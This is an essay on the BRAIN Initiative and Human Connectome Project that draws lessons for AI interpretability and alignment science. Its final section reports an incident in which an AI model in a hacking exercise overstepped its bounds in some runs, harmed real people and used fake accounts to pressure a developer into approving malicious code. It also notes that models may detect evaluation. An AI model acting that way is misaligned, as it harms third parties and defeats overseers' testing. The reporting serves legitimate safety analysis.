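The law that funded the Cancer Moonshot also funded much of the BRAIN Initiative. The initiative's planners chose to build instruments first because they thought nobody could explain the brain with existing ones, and they promised no cure by any date. This makes the initiative the closest precedent for an alignment funder who has no theory to start from.

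### Instruments before answers

After President Obama announced the initiative in April 2013, the director of the NIH asked 15 scientists to plan it. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford led the group. One member, Karl Deisseroth, had helped invent optogenetics, a way of switching chosen brain cells on and off with light. The NIH published the group's plan, *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014.

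The planners concentrated on circuits, the thousands or millions of nerve cells that work together to produce a perception or a movement. Researchers could already study single cells in detail and scan whole regions coarsely, but they could see little at the scale of circuits. They had only recently moved from recording one cell at a time to recording hundreds, and the planners hoped for millions.

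They did not claim to have a theory of the brain. They put "conceptual foundations" for explaining mental processes on the list of things the initiative should produce. They also wrote that psychiatry had gained no fundamentally new class of drugs since the 1970s, largely because nobody understood how the circuits worked or how the drugs acted on them. The list had seven priorities:

- a census of the brain's cell types
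- maps of the connections between cells and between regions
- ways to record many cells at once in a working brain
- ways to change the activity of chosen cells, to test what causes behaviour
- theory and data analysis
- research on people, especially patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons
- the use of all these together to explain thought, emotion and action

The BRAIN Initiative planned to spend its first five years, from fiscal 2016, mainly building tools and the next five mainly using them. Its planners set timetables for tools but not for treatments, and described the initiative "not as a clinically-directed endeavor pointed at specific diseases and patients". They did expect treatments eventually, and gave the example of deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Doctors developed it partly from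 knowledge of the circuits that control movement.

The BRAIN Initiative's planners, like Mary Lasker's allies, compared their project to Apollo. Lasker's allies thought that money and planning would turn existing knowledge into cures, whereas the BRAIN planners meant that they would have to invent a great deal of technology.

They recommended that spending rise to $400 million a year by 2020 and then stay at $500 million a year until 2025, on top of the NIH's existing brain research. They admitted that they had not analyzed the costs in detail and called their estimates "extremely optimistic". The estimates left out the cost of regulatory approval, which might be $100 million to $200 million for a single new human implant.

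Some neuroscientists found the initiative's aim vague. Before the NIH had a plan, a group of scientists had proposed recording every impulse of every cell in a circuit. Partha Mitra, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor, argued in *Scientific American* in 2013 that this goal was poorly chosen. The Human Genome Project had a natural end because a genome can be fully sequenced, but nobody can say when a picture of the working brain is complete. Newsome conceded in Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* that "we won't reach all of these goals."

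The planners wrote that the best sign of a tool's value was its use outside the laboratory that made it. This is a good test, since scientists rarely spend months learning a rival's method unless it works. But it doesn't measure whether the people using the tool understand the brain any better.

### A rise, then a cliff

The NIH awarded $46 million in the first year, and by 2020 the initiative had a budget of $500 million, more than the planners had asked for. The money comes from the ordinary funding Congress gives each year to the ten NIH institutes that run the initiative, and from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added a separate sum for each year from 2017 to 2026.

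John Ngai, the initiative's director, announced the totals for 2020 and 2021. The totals for 2022 to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the 2026 total comes from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Cures Act figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026).

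| Fiscal year | Cures Act ($ million) | Ordinary funding ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| 2021 | 100 | 460 | 560 |
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's funding trouble began in 2023, its best-funded year. Its Cures Act money tripled, as the 2016 law had scheduled, and Congress took the opportunity to cut its ordinary funding by $238 million, or about half. The total still rose by $60 million. In 2024 the Cures Act money fell, also on schedule, and Congress did not restore the ordinary funding. By 2025 the initiative had less than half of its 2023 budget, while the NIH's overall budget had fallen by little more than 1%.

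The BRAIN Initiative's funding recovered by $108 million in 2026, an increase of a third. All but $4 million of that was the last instalment of the Cures Act money that Congress had promised ten years earlier.

Between 2021 and 2025 the initiative received $2.58 billion before adjusting for inflation, slightly more than the $2.5 billion its planners had recommended for those years. But it did not get the steady funding that the planners thought would persuade scientists to build careers around the work. Funding fell in the second half of the plan, when researchers were supposed to turn from making tools to using them. *The BRAIN Initiative* (Miller, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NIH stopped taking new applications for its main programme of circuit research after the 2024 cut.

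### What the money made

The initiative's clearest products are its atlases of brain cells. Cells in the same body have nearly identical genes but use different ones. Researchers separate brain tissue into single cells, read each cell's RNA to see which genes it is using, and have a computer group cells that use similar genes. They then locate each group in thin slices of brain.

In 2023 a network of laboratories funded by the initiative published the first complete atlas of a mammal's brain. It characterises more than 32 million cells across the mouse brain (Ngai, 2024) and sorts them into about 5,300 groups. The same network, with more than 250 scientists, also published 21 papers on human and other primate brains that year. The human atlas is a draft based on about three million cells, while the human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells alone.

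A successor network followed with twelve papers on developing brains. In Bradford's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*, two of the network's leaders describe their findings. Hongkui Zeng's group at the Allen Institute in Seattle showed that the types of nerve cell in the mouse's visual cortex keep diversifying after birth, rather than being fixed when the cells form. Arnold Kriegstein's group in San Francisco found a human cell that can produce three kinds of brain cell. Its pattern of gene use matches that of the stem cells in glioblastoma, a deadly brain cancer.

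The atlases are mainly the initiative's work, in the sense that it organised the laboratories and paid most of the cost, but it did less to invent the method. Miller and colleagues, who include Zeng, say that the network adopted and scaled up the latest techniques for reading single cells.

The initiative also paid for much of the recent work on reaching particular cells. Researchers load a gene into a harmless virus that can pass from the blood into the brain, and attach a short piece of DNA that switches the gene on only in one type of cell. The atlases help them choose that piece of DNA. They can then make those cells light up or stop firing, and could one day make them produce a missing protein.

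Organizations outside the BRAIN Initiative deserve most of the credit for creating the recording tools. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute and two British charities funded the collaboration that developed Neuropixels probes, needles thinner than a hair that record from hundreds of cells at once. The Howard Hughes institute's own laboratories made the most widely used protein that glows when a nerve cell is active, and published it in 2013, before the first BRAIN grant. The initiative's grants were still useful because they helped many laboratories adopt and improve such tools.

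Implants that restore speech also have several origins. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a 45-year-old man whom ALS had left barely able to speak. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to talk, and a computer turned them into words at around 32 words a minute, with about 97% accuracy. Ngai lists speech devices among the advances of BRAIN-funded researchers. But paralysed volunteers were already moving a cursor with an implant in 2004, and Facebook paid for part of the early speech research at the University of California, San Francisco.

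The treatment closest to ordinary patients is adaptive brain stimulation, in which an implant senses brain activity and adjusts its current to match. The initiative supported early trials, and in 2025 American regulators approved a commercial version for Parkinson's disease. It improves on a treatment already in use in the 1990s. Other uses are at a much earlier stage. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which implants responded to signs of fear in the brains of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Montojo runs a foundation that partners with the initiative.

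### A study of the first ten years

The initiative had supported almost 2,000 lead scientists at more than 300 institutions by January 2026, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting* (2026). The most direct attempt to judge their work is *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, which *eLife* published in 2025 with its reviewers' comments. It counts the papers from the part of the initiative that studies how neural circuits work, compares their citations with the median for the field, and looks at social media attention and how popular some of the tools became.

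*eLife*'s editors called the summary useful but the evidence of impact "incomplete", because it had no comparison group. One reviewer explained that scientists who win any competitive grant are likely to write papers cited more than average, so a high score might show only that NIH reviewers pick good applicants. The reviewer guessed that the initiative's advantage was real, but wanted proof.

In reply, the researchers added a group of ordinary NIH grants awarded between 2014 and 2022. That is a fair answer to the reviewer, but scientists cite a method every time they use it, so a programme that builds tools should collect more citations than one that tests ideas, even if both advance the field equally. Citations can show that people use the tools. To learn whether the tools help explain the brain, someone would have to compare what neuroscientists could predict in 2014 with what they can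 predict now, which this study does not attempt.

### Have better tools produced better explanations?

New tools have sometimes led to discoveries. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 cells at once in the visual cortex of mice. Researchers had long treated much of the activity there as random noise, but Stringer's team found that a good part of it followed the movements of the mouse's face, even in the dark. Nobody could have found this pattern by recording a few cells at a time. The result supports the strategy of paying for tools first more than it supports the BRAIN Initiative itself, because charities paid for most of the work.

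A 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording points the other way. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a 1970s computer chip, using a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors. This gave them perfect data, including the full wiring diagram. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run three video games. Some transistors mattered for only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact, these transistors did simple operations that the game happened to need. None of the standard analyses revealed how the chip was organised, which engineers already knew.

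The experiment shows that researchers can have all the measurements they want and still lack an explanation, although a brain differs from a chip and the planners had asked for better theory as well as better data.

Supporters of the initiative partly concede the point. Miller and colleagues write that computational methods that were rare a decade ago have become common, and they credit the initiative's insistence that biologists work with engineers and theorists. But they describe the big discoveries about how whole systems of circuits produce behaviour as "tantalizingly close", so researchers have yet to make them. Although they all work in the field and so have an interest in its budget, their complaint about timing is still strong, because Congress cut the money just as the planned period of discovery was getting under way.

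Some of the initiative's difficulties come from its success at collecting data. *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025), the initiative's proposed agenda for the next decade, reports that the archives hold nearly 12 million gigabytes in nine separate repositories. According to the agenda, researchers cannot discover key relationships between genes, circuits and behaviour while the data remain scattered. Connecting the data is now one of four priorities. Another is therapies aimed at particular circuits, which brings the initiative closer to the clinic than its founders intended.

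Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, thought this agenda was scientifically reasonable but unclear about how the initiative would achieve its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said in The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Moriel Zelikowsky of the University of Utah, one of Miller's co-authors, valued the initiative as the place for risky questions that fit nowhere else in the NIH, and said some proposals no longer have a home.

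Two new kinds of psychiatric drug have reached American patients since the planners complained that there were none, and so far both have come from trial and error rather than from the initiative's maps or tools. Esketamine, approved for depression in 2019, is a form of the old anaesthetic ketamine, which doctors had noticed could lift depression within hours. The schizophrenia drug Cobenfy, approved in 2024, contains a compound that a company had tested against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s, when it seemed to ease patients' delusions.

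That comparison is a little harsh, since ten years is a short time in drug development. Imatinib took 41 years from the first clue to approval. The Allen Institute announced a $400 million effort in June 2026 to turn the atlases into gene therapies for diseases such as Alzheimer's, according to BioCentury's *Allen Institute launches atlas-to-therapy push in neurodegeneration* (2026). Half the money is the institute's own and a quarter comes from the Bezos family. The funding suggests that private donors think the atlases are worth using, though it does not prove that the atlases will lead to treatments.

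### Did the missing deadline make the initiative easier to cut?

Most of the fall in the BRAIN Initiative's budget followed a schedule that Congress wrote in 2016, when the initiative had hardly begun, so it cannot have been a response to the initiative's results. Congress made the damage much worse in 2023 by replacing permanent money with temporary money. The budget table suggests that these decisions explain the losses better than the initiative's focus on tools does, although a programme that promises tools has no obvious group of patients waiting for it and nobody can say what a cut will delay.

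The Moonshot had a deadline, but its fund still ran out in 2023. Congress made up more than half of the cancer institute's loss by raising its ordinary budget, while the BRAIN Initiative's ordinary funding stayed flat. Research on Alzheimer's disease, which had both a deadline and a devoted lobby, kept the large increases it had won. These programmes differ in too many ways to separate the effect of a deadline from that of a feared disease, but the disease looks more important, because cancer and Alzheimer's have voters who know what they want funded.

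The initiative's supporters seem to have drawn this conclusion. In spring 2026, 150 organisations, many of them charities for particular brain diseases, asked Congress to give it $468 million for 2027, as reported in The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026). That equals its ordinary funding in 2022, before the swap. Jennifer French, who chairs the coalition behind the letter, argued that today's research "turns into treatments for tomorrow". The founders had avoided promising treatments by any particular date.

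If Congress holds ordinary funding level, the initiative will have $234 million in 2027, about a third of its peak. The House committee's bill does not replace the Cures Act money. According to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), the bill would raise the neurological institute's budget by $62 million and leave the mental health institute's unchanged. These two institutes receive most of the initiative's funds. Even if the whole increase went to the initiative, it would cover less than a third of the loss.

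Grants have also become harder to get for reasons that affect all of neuroscience. The NIH now pays for more projects in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones. This contributed to a 37% drop in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* (2026). In September 2026 the initiative gave applicants about a month to answer a new call for proposals, which one former grant holder called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

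Tools survive funding cuts better than most research, because a laboratory that has learned to use a probe or a virus can keep using it without the programme that paid for it. Archives lack this advantage because somebody has to store the 12 petabytes, keep the formats compatible and answer users' questions, and short-term grants currently pay for this work. The network that builds the cell atlases is due to finish in 2027.

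## Did the Human Connectome Project's maps explain how the brain works?

The Human Connectome Project, which the NIH launched in 2010, had a clear end point because its main goal was a dataset, whereas the BRAIN Initiative's planners could not say when their work would be complete. The project's scientists had to scan about 1,200 healthy adults and share the results, and they did so in just over six years for about $40 million. The NIH also hoped that the maps would show how differences in wiring make people think and behave differently, and would lead to better treatment, but the project has had much less success with those goals.

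### What the NIH bought

*The Human Connectome Project* (Elam, Glasser and colleagues, 2021) is a history of the project by its members. In 2009 the NIH announced a competition for a single award of up to $30 million, and seven teams applied. The NIH gave the full amount to a consortium led by Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Minnesota, with the University of Oxford as the third main partner. It also gave $8.5 million to a second team, at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, Los Angeles, to build a scanner that could trace nerve fibres more sharply.

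The NIH had asked for up to several hundred participants. The larger consortium chose 1,200 and recruited twins and their siblings to estimate how much genes shape the brain's connections. This was possible partly because it dropped a plan to map the receptors for the brain's chemical signals. It also spent two years improving its scanners and software before the main scanning began.

| Scan | What it measures | What it cannot show |
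|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI | The shape and thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer | Activity or connections |
| Resting functional MRI (an hour) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells while a person lies still | Whether one region drives another, or a third region drives both |
| Task functional MRI (an hour) | The same changes during seven tasks, such as a gambling game | Whether the task depends on the active region |
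| Diffusion MRI | The movement of water, which flows more easily along nerve fibres than across them | Single fibres, or the direction in which signals travel |

The consortium delivered about 1,100 sets of these scans. By September 2021, scientists had published 1,538 papers that cite its grant, and about 1,200 of them came from outside the project. The project did very well by the BRAIN planners' test, which was use by outsiders.

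Elam and colleagues also list mistakes. They did not keep the raw signals from the functional scans, so when a better way of turning signals into images arrived nine months into the main scanning, they could not apply it to the earlier participants' scans. The main scanner had no camera on the participants' eyes, so it is hard to tell who fell asleep during the resting scans.

### From scans to maps

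The project's functional scans divided the brain into cubes two millimetres wide, and a cube of cortex that size holds hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. A "functional connection" between two regions means that their activity rises and falls together. This is a correlation, and the regions may not be directly wired to each other.

Diffusion scans come closer to showing the brain's wiring, but only indirectly. The scanner records which way water moves most easily in each small cube of tissue, and software joins these directions into lines through the brain. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, a review of the method, calls the result "inferential, not photographic".

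*The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography* describes an open competition that measured how often researchers infer the wrong fibre bundles from diffusion scans. The organisers simulated scans of a brain whose bundles they already knew, and 20 research groups submitted 96 reconstructions. Most of the methods found 90% of the true bundles, at least in part, but produced many more false bundles than true ones. Half of the false bundles recurred across research groups, so carelessness cannot explain them. Where two bundles meet inside a cube, a good scan can show two directions, but not whether the bundles cross or touch and bend apart. A sharper scanner makes the cubes smaller but does not remove this ambiguity.

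The project's best-known map avoids some of these problems because it combines several kinds of evidence. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (2016), Glasser, Coalson and colleagues used scans of 210 participants to divide the cortex into areas, drawing borders where properties such as structure, activity and connections changed sharply. They found 180 areas in each hemisphere. Anatomists had already described 83 of them by examining dead brains under the microscope, and the other 97 were new.

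*A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* notes that three groups, two of them working from brain tissue instead of scans, have each identified about 180 areas. The agreement is encouraging, but the borders may still differ between maps, and borders do not explain what an area does with the signals it receives.

From 2015 the NIH extended the project to other ages and to disease. It paid for studies of babies, people aged 5 to 21 and people aged 36 to over 100, and for 14 studies of disorders such as dementia, depression and psychosis, with about 4,000 participants planned. Two larger studies borrowed the project's methods. One follows about 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten, and the other, UK Biobank, plans to scan 100,000 British adults.

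### Why small studies misled people

Data on this scale let scientists measure how strongly brain scans are linked to behaviour. Researchers look for these links by scanning many people, giving them tests or questionnaires, and checking whether, for example, those with a stronger connection between two regions score higher. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) analysed data on about 50,000 people from the Human Connectome Project, UK Biobank and the American children's study.

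The links between brain measurements and traits such as cognitive ability were very weak. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In the children's data, the typical correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that held up in a second group was 0.16. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, which for 0.16 is under 3%.

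Detecting a weak correlation takes a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual significance threshold, researchers need roughly 7.85/*r*² people.

| Correlation | Share of differences accounted for | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | About 30 |
| 0.16 (largest that held up) | 2.6% | About 300 |
| 0.06 (start of the strongest 1%) | 0.4% | About 2,200 |
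| 0.01 (typical) | 0.01% | About 78,000 |

The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, so it can reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.5. These numbers also apply only when researchers test a single link, chosen in advance. In practice they test tens of thousands at once and need a stricter threshold to screen out coincidences. Marek and colleagues calculated that this raises the number of participants needed from the 2,200 in the table to about 9,500.

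Small studies not only missed real links but also produced exaggerated and contradictory results. In a group of 25, chance can move a correlation up or down by about 0.5, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same link. Only the results that chance has exaggerated look significant, and journals tend to publish those. When Marek and colleagues drew pairs of samples with fewer than 500 people in each, a significant link in one sample was also significant in the other only about 5% of the time. With almost 2,000 people in each, this rose to 25%.

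The Human Connectome Project scanned each person at rest for an hour, compared with six minutes in UK Biobank, but the links it found between brain connections and cognitive ability were only slightly stronger. In samples of 900 people from each study, the strongest 1% of correlations started at 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.09 in UK Biobank. The project scanned almost fifty times as many people as a typical imaging study, but that was still too few to find most of the links that people hoped it would reveal.

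Brain imaging is still useful despite this result. Twenty-five people are enough to map how the average brain is organised, and small studies can also track changes within one person or the effects of an injury. But the result undermines one of the project's main promises. When the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) announced the grants, it wrote in *$40 Million Awarded to Trace Human Brain’s Connections* that understanding these connections "promises improved diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders". Marek and colleagues found that scans were linked even more weakly to answers on mental health questionnaires than to scores on cognitive tests.

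### Fewer people or longer scans?

Other scientists accepted that the correlations were weak but disputed how many people a study needs. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that researchers should combine all of a person's connections into one prediction instead of testing each connection separately. Marek's team had also tried this, and its best prediction, for a test of acquired knowledge, reached a correlation of 0.39. But the team had measured its first results on the same people it used to build its prediction formula, which makes any formula look better than it is. Spisak and colleagues built their formula using some participants and tested it on the rest.

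Using Human Connectome Project data, Spisak and colleagues needed only 75 to 500 people to get reliable results for five of six traits. One of the five was age, which can be learned without a scan. They warned against generalising from a few traits in young adults with unusually good scans, and they agreed that studies of single connections need large samples. Their reply supports some moderate-sized studies of cognitive ability, but not the older studies of 25 people.

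The next question was whether to scan more people or to scan each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, compared the two across nine datasets and 76 traits. For scans of up to 20 minutes, prediction accuracy depended on the total scanning time across all participants, so doubling the length of each scan helped about as much as doubling the number of people.

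Longer scans then helped less, for a reason that Ooi and colleagues derived mathematically. A prediction of someone's score has two sources of error. One comes from estimating the average for everybody, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people. The other comes from estimating how a person differs from the average, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/(*N* × *T*), where *T* is the scanning time per person. Scanning more people therefore reduces both errors, while scanning each person for longer reduces only the second. In the Human Connectome Project, predictions of cognitive ability from 200 people scanned for 14 minutes reached a correlation of 0.33. Lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it to 0.40, but increasing the number of people to 700 raised it to 0.45.

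Every participant costs money to recruit, though, so the cheapest design usually had longer scans. Thirty-minute scans were the most cost-effective on average, costing 22% less than ten-minute scans for the same accuracy. The Human Connectome Project's hour of resting scans therefore looks like a reasonable choice. Marek co-authored Ooi's paper, which refines his advice more than it contradicts it. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, also found that repeatability does not depend on sample size alone.

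None of this work has made the links between single connections and behaviour much stronger. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, a 2026 paper on a finding that did not replicate, repeats the advice that such studies typically need thousands of people. It concludes that such scans have yet to reliably show a trace of personality in the brain, not that none exists.

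### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The Human Connectome Project's maps are coarse, but even a map of every connection might not explain how a brain works. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced the connections between its 302 nerve cells in electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. The diagram had a gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 paper, called such a diagram probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

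Research on the worm has supported that caution. The wiring has helped biologists work out particular circuits, such as those that make the worm back away from a touch. But according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, biologists could not use the wiring to predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a Princeton team tested the worm's wiring diagram directly. They used light to activate one nerve cell at a time in living worms and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of cells, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found reliable responses in 6% of them. They also used the diagram to simulate the same experiment and compared the results.

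The diagram was some help. Cells with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did respond more on average. But the simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than guessing the average every time. The agreement stayed poor even when Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements.

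They identified two gaps in the diagram. A picture of a connection often does not show how strong the connection is, or whether it excites or quiets the next cell. The diagram also omits the chemicals that nerve cells release into the tissue, which drift and affect cells that the releasing cells are not connected to. In mutant worms that could not release most of these chemicals, the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better, but still poorly.

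The worms in the experiment were held still and were less active than normal ones. The simulation also relied on common assumptions about how nerve cells behave, so some of the disagreement may come from the simulation and not the map. Even so, the measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 modelling study, also found that the groups of cells that act together in a wiring-based simulation differ from the groups in the Princeton measurements.

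The fruit fly gives more reason for hope. In October 2024 a consortium completed a wiring diagram of the fly's whole brain. Sebastian Seung says in The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* that the diagram has helped researchers predict what circuits do from their structure, though as one of the project's leaders he has an obvious stake in the answer. The next step was to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the largest volume anyone had mapped in such detail, but in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two BRAIN Initiative grants for the work, worth more than $4 million.

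### Testing neuroscience on a computer chip

Wiring is only one kind of data, and neuroscientists might do better if they could also record everything a brain does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined that possibility with an experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

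They first defined what would count as a good explanation of the chip. An engineer can describe how the chip reads an instruction, fetches numbers from small stores called registers, adds them and saves the result. The engineer can also explain the adding circuit in terms of simple logical operations, and those in terms of transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip. A successful method should lead a researcher towards some part of this account.

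| Method from neuroscience | What it found in the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort cells into types by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Damage one part at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the three games needed | They do simple jobs such as addition |
| Match a cell's activity to what is on display | Transistors that seemed to respond to the brightness of the screen | They do not control brightness directly |
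| Average the activity of a region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computing |
| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some true links between regions, and some errors | Signals also flow along paths that the method missed |
| Reduce all activity to a few patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but reveal little about how it computes |

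The results are worrying because only some were wrong, and a brain scientist would have had no way to tell the finding that transistors were tuned to brightness from the correct one about the clock. The psychologist Joshua Brown had made a similar point in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, which imagines a researcher who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for video.

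Brains differ from chips in several ways. Nerve cells are noisy, slow and varied, they work in parallel, and a brain can often compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording therefore advise caution about applying the lesson to brains. But they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since its parts are nearly identical and never behave at random.

A better objection is that Jonas and Kording ran poor experiments. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, whereas Jonas and Kording used whole games as tasks and studied only the first seconds of each. They counted a transistor as essential if the game failed to draw its first picture without it. They concede that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum, but they doubt that anyone can find a task that uses only one function of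 a brain. They also concede that a researcher who suspected the chip contained adding circuits could have looked for them.

The experiment therefore does not show that a neuroscientist with a good hypothesis and well-chosen experiments would fail. The complete wiring diagram was also useful because it let engineers build the working simulation, although copying a machine is easier than explaining how it works.

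### What this means for looking inside AI systems

In 2017, Jonas and Kording extended the comparison to artificial neural networks, writing that researchers had made progress on networks that classify images but that more complex ones were "still completely opaque". Anyone with a network's files can read every value in it, so a lack of data is not the main obstacle here either. A part that responds to a topic, or whose removal makes a task fail, may be no more meaningful than a "Donkey Kong transistor".

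AI researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists. They can run the same network millions of times, choose inputs that isolate one ability, and change any value to see what happens. Jonas and Kording wished they could do roughly these experiments on brains. But nobody designed the network's internal workings, so no engineer can check whether an explanation of them is correct.

Jonas and Kording's main recommendation was that neuroscientists try their methods first on systems whose workings are already known. AI researchers can do the same by building a small network that follows a known procedure and checking whether their methods recover it. A method that succeeds may still not work on a vastly larger commercial model, but one that fails on the small network is unlikely to do better on the large one.

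## How much of a science does AI alignment have in 2026?

Alignment researchers look inside networks, but they also train systems in different ways, test how they behave and read what the systems write while they work. Four questions help show how far the whole field has got: whether researchers agree on what causes the problem, whether they agree on a measure of success, whether their experiments give quick and reliable results, and whether newcomers can learn routine methods. Cancer researchers could not fully answer these questions in 1971 either, but they had a much better measure of success than alignment researchers have now.

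| Question | Cancer research in 1971 | AI alignment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed cause | No. Researchers suspected viruses, chemicals and radiation, but did not know how any of them made a cell malignant | In outline. Training can reward the wrong behaviour, but nobody can predict from a training recipe which behaviour will result |
| Agreed measure of success | Yes. Deaths, ideally in a randomised trial | No. Developers rely on tests that a system can pass for the wrong reasons |
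| Quick and honest experiments | Both for leukaemia, but usually one or the other for solid tumours | Quick, but honest only for some questions |
| Routine methods | Yes, such as the mouse screen and drug trials | Yes, though some researchers think they address the wrong problems |

### What makes a system misbehave?

Few alignment researchers dispute the general cause of misalignment, which is that training strengthens whatever earns a good score, whether or not developers wanted it. This explains failures after they happen, but it does not let developers predict which failures a given course of training will produce. Doctors in 1971 similarly knew that smoking caused lung cancer, but not what smoke did to cells or which smokers would fall ill.

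An incident in July 2026 shows how much is missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

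Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the documents it publishes with new models, but this did not prevent the incidents. Both terms describe behaviour, much as doctors in 1971 classified tumours by their appearance. They do not identify what in the training produced the behaviour, or why it appeared in 9 runs and not in the other 34.

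Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. If better training explains the improvement, developers have found a remedy, but if the newer models were just more aware that they were being evaluated, developers may only have made the problem harder to see.

### What single neurons do

Researchers might settle such disputes if they could read the cause directly from the network. A network consists of neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one number and pass it on. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have built tools to separate the concepts before trying to interpret the network.

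Concepts can share a neuron when they seldom occur together. For example, one neuron might respond to both legal contracts and birdsong. Few texts mention both, so the activity of other neurons usually distinguishes them. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, but a researcher who looks at one neuron alone may misread it.

Even if researchers could separate every concept in a model, they might not be able to predict much about what it will do. A demanding test of their understanding would be to have someone examine only a model's neurons, predict when the model will misbehave, and then run it to check. An attack on a stranger's software takes many neurons acting together over many steps, and a list of what each one does alone does not show what they will do together.

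The history of chronic myeloid leukaemia gives some idea of how far alignment still has to go. Researchers discovered the disease's abnormal chromosome more than twenty years before they identified the enzyme that a drug could block. Alignment researchers may make comparable progress faster, since they can change a neuron and rerun the model at once.

### No equivalent of counting deaths

Cancer doctors could count deaths even when they lacked a theory of the disease, but alignment researchers have no measure as dependable. The best evidence of this comes from attempts to measure AI risk.

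Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, its knowledge of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It stated its conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" because there is no theory from which to calculate a probability. It also conceded that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe".

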